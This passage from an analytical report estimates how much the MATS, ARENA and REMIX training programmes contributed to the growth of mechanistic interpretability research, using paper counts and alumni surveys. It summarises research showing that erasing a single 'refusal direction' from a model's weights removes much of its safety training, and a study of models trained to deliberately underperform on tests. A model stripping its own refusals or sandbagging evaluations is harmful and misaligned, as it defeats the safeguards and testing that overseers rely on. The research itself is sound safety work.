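MATS may have been working from incomplete data, because 57 per cent of either 27 or 36 is not a whole number of people. Its two surveys of the group had 16 and 18 replies. The 75 per cent figure covers blog posts and published code as well as papers.

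MATS chose 63 scholars from 429 applicants, and the 36 who joined the extension also needed their mentor's support, their own funding and a good research plan. Counting only publications by extension scholars, 27 of the original 63, or 43 per cent, published in some form, and between 24 and 33 per cent had a peer-reviewed paper. The true shares are probably higher, since some of the others may have published too.

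MATS did not separate these results by topic. About half the talks at the end of the main programme were on interpretability, but the share of papers may have been different. Interpretability scholars might have published more often than others because their experiments were quick, or less often because reviewers found their results hard to judge.

Nanda's own figures are the best available for interpretability alone. By August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he counted 15 papers at top conferences. He wrote that the typical scholar published at least one such paper as joint first author, and that all his recent scholars had done so. If each of the 15 papers had two joint first authors, at most 30 of the 50 researchers, or 60 per cent, could have had one. That is consistent with his claim about the typical scholar, but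 well below the rate he reported for recent scholars. Some of the 50 may have had papers still under review.

In August 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni and more than 215 publications across all subjects, or about one publication for every three alumni. Many publications have several MATS authors, and the alumni include people who work on policy and others who finished only recently. MATS also reports an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the publications, more than a quarter of the total, have each been cited at least 59 times, so the citations are spread across many papers.

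Conference acceptance is a rough measure of quality. Nanda wrote in 2023 that work reviewers liked had little to do with good interpretability research, and that trying to please them could distort the choice of project. He preferred to do the research first, then decide whether to submit it. Promising applicants a conference paper makes it harder for a program to work that way, although the paper may be worth the compromise for newcomers without a reputation.

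### From clock arithmetic to refusal

Bilal Chughtai wrote *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) with Nanda and Lawrence Chan. It was one of the first papers to come out of Nanda's mentoring, and it grew out of a puzzle Nanda had mentioned at a party. The Inside View's interviewer recalled seeing Chughtai present it at ICML, another major conference, with SERI MATS as the only logo.

Nanda had earlier studied a tiny network that learned modular addition, in which totals start again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 gives 3. The network appeared to treat each number as a rotation and to add two numbers by making one rotation after the other. Seven twelfths of a turn followed by eight twelfths ends in the same position as three twelfths.

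Chughtai and his co-authors asked whether networks solve other problems the same way. Take the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each rearrangement *a* corresponds to a table of numbers ρ(*a*), called a representation, and multiplying two tables gives the table for doing both rearrangements:

ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*)

They proposed that the network learns such tables, multiplies the two it needs and finds the answer that matches the product. Several sets of tables obey the rule. When they trained the same network from different random starting points, it did not always learn the same sets, although it learned some more often than others. This was evidence against the strong form of universality, the idea that similar networks always learn the same algorithm. By the time of the interview, Nanda knew of a fairly convincing challenge to their account of how the network worked.

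Alex Turner's MATS stream moved from explaining models to controlling them. In *Steering GPT-2-XL by Adding an Activation Vector* (2023), which Turner lists among his group's achievements, he, his mentee Lisa Thiergart and others recorded the model's internal values for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference to its internal values as it continued a new text. Without further training, the model could give a sentence that began with hatred an affectionate ending.

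Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues applied a related idea to safety training in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They credited the work to Nanda's winter 2023–24 stream, and it appeared at NeurIPS. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests and averaged the internal values for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and scaling it to length 1 gives a list of numbers *r*. To erase this direction from a model's internal values *x*, they subtracted the part of *x* that points along it:

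*x′* = *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*

Suppose each list has only two numbers, with *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (5, 10). Then *r* · *x* = 11, and subtracting 11*r* from *x* gives *x′* = (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). This has no component along *r*, since 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. The part of *x* at right angles to *r* stays the same.

The researchers found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The models' other abilities changed little. The researchers could also make the erasure permanent by editing a model's weights (its learned numbers), so anyone who can download the weights can cheaply remove much of the model's safety training.

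This result suited a short programme well. The experiment was simple enough to explain in an equation, and the outcome was easy to see because a model either answers a request or declines. It also concerned large models that people use, a connection Nanda had found lacking in many toy-model projects. But the researchers found only a switch near the end of the process by which a model decides that a request is harmful, and they did not explain most of the circuit that leads to it.

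### Joseph Bloom, from scholar to team leader

Joseph Bloom was in the same cohort of Nanda's scholars as Arditi. He had already posted a study in February 2023 of how a small transformer trained to play simple games made its decisions, so MATS did not introduce him to the field. He also helped maintain TransformerLens for a time. He later wrote SAE Lens, a software package for training and studying sparse autoencoders, which supported the newer technique in some of the ways TransformerLens had supported activation patching.

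Bloom then mentored newcomers himself at the LASR programme, where he supervised the team behind *A is for Absorption*, a paper on a flaw in sparse autoencoders. MATS now lists him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. His team works on the risk that people lose control of such systems and on ways to monitor them.

One of the team's recent papers, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, is about models that deliberately do badly on tests. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains some models to hide their abilities and another group tries to identify those models. The results matter to governments that rely on tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. The work also uses a skill that Nanda looks for in applicants, which is to suspect that a result has a different explanation from the apparent one.

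Bloom has called MATS the best way to learn quickly and build a network in AI safety. In 2025, Nanda counted two people from his stream, including Bloom, who were leading research teams at the institute, and seven others who were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. Bloom had research and programming experience before MATS, so he might have found a similar job without it.

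## How much the field grew from 2022 to 2025

The main AI conferences had nearly eight times as many papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" in 2025 as in 2023. Some of that increase came from the growth of AI research as a whole, and some from researchers relabelling work they were already doing. It is much harder to tell how much the number of people in the field grew, because the available headcounts are based on different rules.

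### Two counts of papers

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted main-track papers at five conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. Their software picked out key phrases from each paper's title and any keywords its authors supplied, then merged variants of a phrase into a single label.

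In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the phrases "mechanistic interpretability" and "explainable artificial intelligence". Explainable artificial intelligence is a much larger field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
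| All papers at those conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| Web of Science, "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| Web of Science, "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | – |

Both series for mechanistic interpretability grew by a factor of 7.7 in two years. The match is a coincidence, since they cover different years and the database series starts from only three papers. With one more paper in 2022, the database series would have grown less than sixfold. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also mention that a search for the same phrase found 24 papers in total, fewer than the 35 in their annual figures. Their search for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning" found only five papers from 2024.

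The conference series deserves more weight because it has larger numbers and a fixed list of venues. It has no published figure for 2022, but the topic passed a novelty test, which implies that fewer than three papers a year had the label before 2022. The count doubled in 2024 and almost quadrupled in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban think it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. That projection is speculative. When they tested their method for spotting topics about to grow quickly on data from 2022, only 19 of the 71 topics it picked went on to triple.

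### What the counts miss

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two problems with searching for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". The search misses papers that study a network's mechanisms without using the term, and it finds papers that use similar words about something else, such as a medical study that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of brain tumours. The first problem affects some of the field's best-known work. Khanbayov and Kurban's software would not label the paper by Arditi and his colleagues as mechanistic interpretability based on the words "refusal" or "a single direction", so the paper would get the label only if its keywords included the term.

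The share of research missing from paper counts probably shrank over this period, which would make the field's growth look faster than it was. If the share had stayed constant, the growth rate would still be right. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), researchers in the field shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023. Some people in AI alignment argued against publishing, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. A researcher who wrote a forum post in 2022 and a similar conference paper in 2025 would raise the annual count by one without having done any more research.

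### Who counts as mechanistic

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image models. He used it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The distinction was clear in computer vision. In 2021 his group turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing studies of the internals of language models since at least 2016, using probes, attention weights and single neurons, and they had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

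Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. These meanings differ on whether the term covers, for example, a study in which a linguist with no connection to AI safety trains a probe to read from a model's internal values whether a noun is singular or plural, but does not alter those values to see what happens.

| Meaning | What qualifies | Does the linguist's study count? |
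|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the model | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on the model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research by the community that grew up around AI safety | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Even experts struggled to apply the term consistently. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but he didn't class the paper he credited with the technique that way. That paper used patching to edit facts stored in a model. Other researchers had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers into the two communities by the lead authors' background and contacts, because the methods overlapped too much to separate them that way.

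Relations between the communities were tense at first. NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools and ignoring the literature. Many of them later adopted the newcomers' term, "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest they had some practical reasons to do so, since students wanted to work on the subject and funders were looking for people to give grants to.

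Their account comes from close observers but rests partly on social media posts, and they do not say how many researchers changed their vocabulary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also describe scattered communities converging on the term and treat work from as early as the 1980s as part of its history. This support is only partly independent, since Saphra is a co-author. Under the survey's strict definition, a study must examine the model's internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect, so the linguist's probe would not qualify. The survey still covers probes at length, because a probe can suggest where to intervene.

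By 2025, a paper's topic no longer showed which community it came from. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for that year's workshop, including a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Counting only papers from the newer workshops would exclude that benchmark, even though a search for sparse autoencoders would find it.

### Doubling the count without adding anyone

Suppose 100 researchers study the inside of neural networks and each publishes one paper a year. In the first year, 20 call their work mechanistic interpretability and the other 80 call it probing or model analysis. If 20 of those 80 switch to the new name the next year, the number of mechanistic interpretability papers doubles from 20 to 40, although the same 100 people have again written 100 papers.

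More generally,

labelled papers = researchers × papers per researcher × share of papers with the label

so the growth in labelled papers is the product of the growth in each of the three. Take the increase from 13 to 100 conference papers. If the share with the label doubled and each researcher published half as many papers again, the number of researchers grew by a factor of 7.7 / (2 × 1.5), or about 2.6. If the share tripled and output per person doubled, it grew by only 7.7 / (3 × 2), or about 1.3. These are invented values, but the paper counts alone cannot rule out either case.

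The timing of the increase doesn't show how much of it came from relabelling. Authors submitted most of the papers for the 2025 conferences between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, and Saphra and Wiegreffe described the spread of the name in October 2024, so relabelling could explain much of the increase. But they also described a burst of new work on sparse autoencoders after Anthropic published promising results in 2023, and many of those papers would have been new research under any name. Separating the two effects would require classifying each year's papers by what the researchers did, using one definition throughout.

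### Growth beyond machine learning as a whole

The five conferences accepted 63 per cent more papers in 2025 than in 2023, so a topic that merely kept its place would have grown by that much. Mechanistic interpretability went from one paper in 932 to one in 198, which means its share of all papers rose by a factor of

(100 / 19,800) / (13 / 12,121) ≈ 4.7.

Preprints give a similar benchmark. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) estimates that the number of new computer science articles on the preprint server arXiv grew by 25.2 per cent a year in 2023–2025, up from 9.5 per cent a year in 2020–2022. The faster rate compounds to 57 per cent over two years, close to the conferences' 63 per cent. Computer science is broader than machine learning, but using this benchmark only changes the excess from 4.7 to 4.9.

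In Web of Science, the number of papers on explainable AI slightly more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. The ratio of mechanistic interpretability papers to explainable AI papers grew by a factor of 3.6, though this figure is also uncertain because the mechanistic interpretability count starts at three.

The number of papers under the broader label "interpretability" helps check whether the growth comes from researchers adopting the word "mechanistic". Adding that word to work already described as interpretability would not raise this count, and might lower it if the software then filed the paper under the narrower label. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the broader label's best year between 2023 and 2025 had 4.4 times as many papers as 2022. The total number of papers at the five conferences grew by a factor of 2.3 from 2022 to 2025. If the best year was 2025, as seems likely in a growing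 field, interpretability's share of the total almost doubled.

A defensible estimate is therefore that the field's share of machine-learning papers grew two- to fivefold, which corresponds to about four to eight times as many papers. The lower end is based on the assumption that mechanistic work has grown only as fast as interpretability in general since 2022. The upper end is based on growth in the use of the label since 2023, counting every paper that uses it. Use of the label probably grew even more from 2022, but much of the field's work that year never reached a conference, so a ratio based on 2022 would mostly measure the move from forums to journals and proceedings.

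### Workshops with changing rules

Dedicated workshops should provide an independent measure of the field's growth, because their organisers decide what belongs to the field. The first academic workshop took place at ICML in 2024. Its announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, called it "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. A second followed at NeurIPS in 2025 and a third at ICML in July 2026.

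*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third workshop, puts attendance at the second at more than 600. This is the clearest sign of the field's popularity, but it is a single figure from people arguing for another workshop. It could also include NeurIPS attendees with only a passing interest who came for an hour.

The organisers do not seem to have published a submission total for 2025, so the workshops provide no growth rate for submissions or acceptances. Even a full set of totals would be hard to compare because the eligibility rules changed. In 2024 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop allowed papers that were under review elsewhere, but not those that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In their call for papers, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) promised "an expansive view"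 of what would advance the field. The following year, according to *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the workshop welcomed papers that the main ICML conference had already accepted. Submissions could therefore have risen even if researchers had written no more papers.

### How many people

Technical AI safety as a whole had about 300 full-time researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, by one estimate, which is the closest thing to a headcount for interpretability. The estimator looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader was surprised by how few people the estimate included at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the main employers of interpretability researchers. Interpretability may have grown faster or slower than the rest of AI safety, and a count of safety organisations probably misses many university researchers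 who study language models for reasons other than safety.

Nanda guessed that 30 to 50 people were active in mechanistic interpretability in 2023. The 600 visitors to the 2025 workshop are 15 times the midpoint of that guess, but this ratio doesn't measure the field's growth because workshop visitors were not necessarily active in the field.

The spread across institutions is easier to see. Only a few groups did this work in 2022, whereas "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (Sharkey et al., 2025) had authors from nearly 20 institutions. But some of these authors were not newcomers. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, for example, had co-written a 2021 paper on how single neurons in the language model BERT can mislead researchers. Counting him as part of the field in 2025 but not in 2021 would make relabelling look like growth, a problem the paper counts share.

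The number of people working in mechanistic interpretability almost certainly rose, but the evidence does not support a range. A better estimate would count authors who published, say, at least two papers a year that met a fixed definition of the field, and would include forum posts for the early years. Until someone does that, the doubling of technical AI safety is a useful comparison, but not a measure of how much mechanistic interpretability grew.

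## How much of the growth the entry routes caused

By the end of 2025 several hundred people had gone through MATS, ARENA or REMIX, and many of them were doing interpretability research. Nobody knows how many of these researchers would have entered the field without the programmes, so we can't tell how many the programmes added.

### The calculation

Let *N* be the number of different people who went through the programmes, and *r* the share of them who were doing interpretability research in 2025. Let *c* be the share of those researchers whom the field would have lacked without the programmes, and *G* the increase in the number of interpretability researchers since 2022. Then

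share of growth caused by the programmes = *N* × *r* × *c* / *G*

Only *N* is close to a measured number. In its call for applicants, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years. ARENA had about 115 participants in rounds 2.0 to 6.0, if we take the 16 survey replies from round 2.0 as its size. REMIX probably had 30 to 50. Together, the three programs had about 600 places.

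The calculation should count someone who took ARENA in 2023 and joined MATS in 2024 as one new researcher. LinkedIn profiles suggest that about 3 per cent of MATS alumni moved directly between the two programmes. People often leave short courses off their profiles, so it seems safer to subtract about 50 people than 15, which leaves roughly 550.

The share *r* is partly a guess, because MATS covers many subjects. In an announcement of the same round, MATS wrote that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. Its current website, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gives 75 per cent for all alumni. Neither figure is specific to interpretability. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52 per cent of that round's final talks featured interpretability, but MATS planned at the time to reduce the subject's dominance. If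 30 to 45 per cent of the alumni in safety work on interpretability, MATS has contributed about 110 to 160 interpretability researchers. ARENA and REMIX may have added 10 to 30 more. A reasonable range for all three programmes is 100 to 200 people, or 18 to 36 per cent of the participants.

A new researcher counts toward *c* only if they would not have entered the field without the entry route and nobody else would have taken their place. If a company had one vacancy and hired a MATS graduate over an equally good applicant from a university, MATS changed who got the job but did not enlarge the field.

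Nanda's problem list and ARENA's online exercises have no participants to count, so this formula leaves out people who used only those.

### What 72 alumni reported in 2024

MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. It reported that 78 per cent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

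The 78 per cent figure is weaker evidence of the programme's effect than it first appears. MATS combined people who answered "possibly" with those who answered "probably", so the figure doesn't show how many thought the programme had made the difference. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance that they would never have written a paper without MATS can truthfully answer "possibly". The question also applies only to people who had a publication, so the 78 per cent is probably a share of fewer than 72 people. And a researcher who would not have written one particular paper might have written another.

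Ten per cent of respondents thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded the research organisation Timaeus after MATS, said that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

Thirty per cent of respondents would have taken part without a stipend. In an earlier survey, which MATS used to set its winter 2023–24 stipend, 35 per cent would have done so, and the average alumnus would have accepted $2,160 a month. MATS chose $4,800, noting that alumni already knew how valuable the programme had been and that the survey missed anyone who couldn't afford to come. Still, people willing to do three months of unpaid research are unusually motivated, and many of them would have kept looking for another way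 into the field.

### What the missing replies could hide

If 72 people were 46 per cent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and 85 of them did not reply. Suppose that 78 per cent of respondents, or 56 people, were working on AI alignment. Everyone who failed to reply might have left the field, or everyone might have stayed. The share among all alumni therefore lies between

56 / 157 ≈ 36 per cent and (56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90 per cent.

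Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't establish where between them the true share lies. If half of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share would be 63 per cent. The share among respondents is probably higher than the true share, because people who have stayed in a field are easier to reach and have more reason to help a programme they credit with their careers.

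The same problem affects the answers about publications. More replies would not fully solve it, because even if all 157 alumni had answered, they would have been guessing what they would have done without the program.

### The survey of 2025

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey. The published analysis is unsigned, but it almost certainly came from MATS staff or someone working for them, because its author used internal MATS application records to plan the autumn 2026 selection round. In an overview of the whole project, MATS (2026) warned against treating the survey as unbiased, because alumni chose whether to answer and successful ones were more likely to. It recommended using the results as an upper bound.

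The main table covers 106 of the respondents, grouped by round. In total, 68 of them (64 per cent) reported a publication after MATS, 35 (33 per cent) had a paper at a top conference, and 49 had received funding.

The employment figures in the same table are unusable, probably because somebody miscoded the answers. They imply that 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, a company building the most advanced AI systems. Some safety researchers do work at such companies, but in one group the table lists all 18 respondents at a frontier lab and 17 at a safety organisation as well. The accompanying text gives a much lower range for safety organisations, from 50 to more than 80 per cent.

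The publication figures are more useful because we can check them. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a list of fellows' publications that does not depend on who answered a survey. Both sources list each person under the last round they attended. A round ending in ".1" is an extension.

| Last round attended | Survey respondents with a publication | Fellows on the publication list with a publication |
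|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 6.1 | 27 of 33 (82%) | 90 of 126 (71%) |
| 7.0 to 8.1 | 34 of 63 (54%) | 113 of 169 (67%) |

In the earlier rounds, respondents had published more often than fellows in general, as expected if successful people were more likely to reply. The difference is only 11 percentage points, and with 33 respondents some of it could be chance. In the later rounds, respondents had published less often than fellows in general, probably because MATS updated the list after the survey, when recent fellows had had more time to publish. The comparison is rough, since the two sources may define a publication differently, but it suggests that non-response distorts MATS's figures by much less than the worst case. Based on the survey alone, the share of fellows in these eight groups with a publication could have been between 21 and 88 per cent. Based on the list, it is 69 per cent.

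The alumni also reported how MATS had helped them. They mentioned improved skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Individual support from MATS staff had 13 mentions. According to the analysis, connections and a stronger CV dominated the list and alumni named skills less often, but this is true only if the other categories are added together.

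Skills and references affect the field's growth differently. Someone who learns to run good experiments can do research they couldn't do before. A reference from Nanda helps its holder beat other applicants, some of whom would otherwise have taken the job, so part of the benefit alumni feel comes from displacing other people. References can still be useful, since they save employers the work of finding good people and may persuade a cautious employer to hire someone at all.

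### What scholars would have done that winter

At the start of the winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely be doing if the program did not exist. Twenty-four per cent said they would be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent said they would be doing it with one. Another 21 per cent expected to be working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13 per cent expected to be taking classes. One scholar expected to do "similar research but more independently and with less mentorship".

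These answers are better evidence than the alumni surveys because nobody yet knew how the programme would turn out and nearly all the scholars seem to have responded. About 37 per cent would have been doing alignment research that winter without MATS. The true figure could be a little lower, because the form called for one answer but, according to MATS's summary, people could give several. MATS therefore brought at most roughly 63 per cent of the scholars into research that season.

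The limit for 2025 must be lower. Some of the people who would otherwise have been writing software or finishing a degree would have moved into interpretability a year later. Eight scholars would have had a mentor anyway, and seven of them were undergraduates or graduate students.

Without MATS, one scholar would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in Berkeley. If Astra had not existed either, they would have continued their doctoral research. Losing MATS alone would have made little difference to this person, but losing every training programme could have made a larger one. The combined effect of the routes is therefore larger than the sum of the effects of closing each one alone.

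### What a head start is worth

In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS wrote that it had "accelerated" its 446 fellows, a weaker claim than having created 446 researchers. Acceleration still makes a growing field larger at any given time, because it includes people who would otherwise have joined later.

Suppose that every participant would have entered the field anyway, but *d* months later, and that the number of participants doubles every *T* months. On a given day, the share of them who would be missing without the programmes is

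1 − 2^(−*d*/*T*).

MATS's own totals rose from 446 around the start of 2026 to 631 in August, a doubling time of very roughly 18 months. At that rate, if participants would have entered the field six months later without the programmes, 21 per cent of them would be missing from it. A delay of a year would leave 37 per cent missing. So even if the programmes only ever helped people who were certain to enter the field, *c* might be 0.2 or more in 2025. It would shrink if the programmes stopped growing, because the late entrants would catch up.

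The 2024 survey suggests shorter delays for most alumni, since only 24 per cent reported that MATS had brought their publication forward by a month or more. But that figure covers only publication, and the delay in starting a career may be longer.

### Rejected applicants

The obvious way to measure *c* is to compare people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed out. If 60 per cent of the accepted group and 45 per cent of the rejected group are doing interpretability research two years later, the programme probably accounts for most of the 15-point difference. No programme has published such a comparison, though ARENA has made one and kept it private.

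The evidence about rejected applicants is mixed. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote that many of them are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety research, who cannot find a better option. He thought independent research was worse for them than a programme. He also thought that without MATS, a junior researcher would have applied for a grant, moved to a city with other researchers and hoped to find a mentor there.

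If capable people have no other route into the field, each extra place in MATS could add a researcher. But if there are many capable people, employers can more easily replace any one of them. Which effect matters more depends on whether training places or jobs are scarcer.

Many rejected applicants try again. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 earlier applicants among the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026, or 26 per cent. They did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them passed the early stages. Some had presumably improved without MATS, but they were still applying, so they may not have found another way into the field. The figure leaves out people who gave up and those who no longer needed MATS because they had found a research job.

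Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would be informative because selection is noisy. Across three rounds, the information in applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, according to MATS. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 people from Nanda's training phase who had failed the central filter. Mentors still selected eight of them (57 per cent), mostly through Nanda's separate process. People on either side of a cut-off like this must often be about equally good, so a later difference in their careers would be due more to the programme than to differences between them.

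MATS already has applicants it could compare in such a study. For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more applicants. If around 60 per cent of each group went on to work in AI safety, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 15 percentage points between them. A study of interpretability alone might have only half as many people in each group, which would raise that figure to about 21 points. MATS would need to combine several rounds, or pool its records with other programmes, to detect a modest effect.

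Even a large study of this kind would measure the effect only on people near the cut-off. MATS believes that most of its impact comes from its most promising applicants, who were never close to rejection. They may contribute the most research, but they would also have had the best chance of finding a mentor or a job without MATS. It is hard to guess whether *c* is higher or lower for them.

### Alumni among authors and staff

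Lists of authors can be used to check the share of the field's newcomers that the calculation implies came through the programmes. By August 2025, scholars in Nanda's stream had 15 papers at top conferences. From 2023 to 2025, the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's count had 140 papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability". The number of papers from this one stream was therefore equal to about 11 per cent of the number labelled.

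Some of the 15 papers are not among the 140, and many other interpretability papers also lack the label, so the stream's true share would be smaller. Counting papers from other MATS streams and the other programmes would raise the programmes' combined share. It seems plausible that between a tenth and a third of interpretability papers have a programme participant among their authors.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" has 29 authors, of whom at least four (14 per cent) had been MATS scholars: Chughtai, Conmy, Bloom and Hoogland. The organisers invited prominent people, so the author list isn't a random sample of the field.

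We know less about how much the entry routes contributed to the growth in staff. Nanda counts seven former scholars doing interpretability at leading AI companies, so his stream is a real source of recruits. To work out their share, we would need the total number of people on those teams, including those who came from physics, software or a doctorate in language processing, but the companies do not publish that breakdown.

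A proper check would compare every name on the interpretability workshops' papers with the programmes' lists of participants. This would measure *N* × *r* / *G*, the share of newcomers who attended a programme, without estimating the three terms separately, but *c* would still be unknown.

### Companies, universities and open models

The field would have grown even without the four routes. Anthropic had published its work on circuits in language models before REMIX began. Its results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 gave researchers elsewhere a technique to copy, and in 2024 it applied the technique to one of its commercial models. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and later Goodfire also paid people to do this research full-time, and training programmes can lead to careers in interpretability only if such jobs exist.

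MATS lists sparse autoencoders among the research agendas its fellows helped develop. The fellows did contribute, but Anthropic was working on the same idea at the same time, so the technique would probably have spread without them.

Universities had been training people to study language models for years. A doctorate often takes four to six years, so many of the students who published in 2025 had started before ARENA existed. Some took up mechanistic interpretability because their supervisors did, and others relabelled an existing project as mechanistic interpretability. The university groups also deserve some of the credit for some of the programmes' successes. REMIX's greater-than paper had three authors, two of whom were already doctoral students, and 28 per cent of MATS's scholars in winter 2023–24 had a doctorate or were working towards one.

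Open models made the research possible for anyone outside the companies. From 2023, outside researchers could download models much more capable than GPT-2, such as Meta's Llama. In 2024 DeepMind released a large free collection of trained sparse autoencoders. A student at almost any university could test an idea on a model that behaved like popular chatbots. Public interest in those chatbots must have drawn many students to the subject, whether or not they had heard of MATS.

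The number of labelled papers almost quadrupled in 2025, which fits these explanations well. The London and Berkeley programmes also grew, but much more slowly.

### Why the causes add up to more than 100 per cent

Suppose that in 2022, 100 people are interested in interpretability and 10 per cent of them become researchers. Company research and open models then triple the number of interested people to 300, while the training routes double the share who become researchers to 20 per cent. The number of researchers rises by 50, from 10 to 60.

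Without the routes, the field would have had 30 researchers (10 per cent of 300) instead of 60, so the routes account for 30 of the 50 added, or 60 per cent. Without the companies and open models, it would have had 20 (20 per cent of 100), so they account for 40 of the 50, or 80 per cent. The shares add up to 140 per cent because part of the increase needed both causes. Alone, the routes would have added only 10 researchers.

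The example shows that the companies and the programmes could both have played a large role in the growth. It also shows that the programmes would have achieved much less in a field without public models and jobs.

Conmy's move from Nanda's stream to DeepMind and Nina Panickssery's career both show the causes reinforcing one another. Panickssery came to MATS in summer 2023, published a paper on steering Meta's Llama 2 by changing its internal values, joined Anthropic, and then mentored later MATS groups. MATS alumni have also joined David Bau's university lab.

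Researchers who have never attended a programme can still benefit from one through tools like Bloom's SAE Lens. Marius Hobbhahn, who went through MATS in winter 2022–23, said that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened" without it, because the founders got to know and trust each other there. Apollo then hired interpretability researchers and published its own list of project ideas. If Hobbhahn is right, MATS deserves some credit for people who are not on its participant lists.

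The programmes took time that experienced researchers could have spent on research. In winter 2023–24, 74 per cent of the mentors who answered a survey said mentoring had taken time from their projects outside MATS. Some would have mentored in another programme anyway. The lost research time does not change the number of researchers, but it reduces the programmes' effect on the number of papers.

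### A range for the programmes

The field has no reliable headcount, so any value of *G* is an assumption. The table uses an increase of 400 to 600 people, loosely based on attendance at the 2025 workshop.

| Term | Low estimate | Middle | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different participants by the end of 2025 (*N*) | 550 | 550 | 550 | Mostly counted, with a guess about overlap |
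| Share doing interpretability research (*r*) | 18% | 27% | 36% | Partly measured for MATS, guessed for the others |
| Share whom the field would otherwise have lacked (*c*) | 15% | 30% | 50% | Guessed |
| Increase in researchers (*G*) | 600 | 450 | 400 | Assumed |
| Share of growth caused by the programmes | 2.5% | 10% | 25% | Calculated |

The middle value of *c* would be right if, for example, 60 per cent of the interpretability participants would not have been in the field in 2025 without the programmes, and half of those took places that no other newcomer would have filled. The high value is below the 63 per cent from MATS's winter survey because some of those people would have entered later. The low value assumes that the programmes mostly helped people who were already entering the field.

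In the middle case, a third of the field's newcomers attended a programme, which is at the upper end of the range suggested by paper counts. In the high case, half did, which is hard to reconcile with the number of university authors. If the field gained 1,000 researchers, the middle estimate would fall from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

However, the calculation leaves out the problem list, the online exercises, the software that participants wrote and the organisations they founded. These could plausibly raise the middle estimate by half, though there is no good way to measure their effect.

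The three programmes therefore probably caused between 3 and 25 per cent of the growth in the number of interpretability researchers from 2022 to 2025, and the best single guess is about 10 per cent. The weakest assumption in this estimate is the value of *c*. Raising it from 15 to 50 per cent more than triples the result. A researcher could establish most of the other terms from lists of names, but estimating *c* would require looking at the careers of comparable people who never got a place.

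## What the entry routes did to research quality

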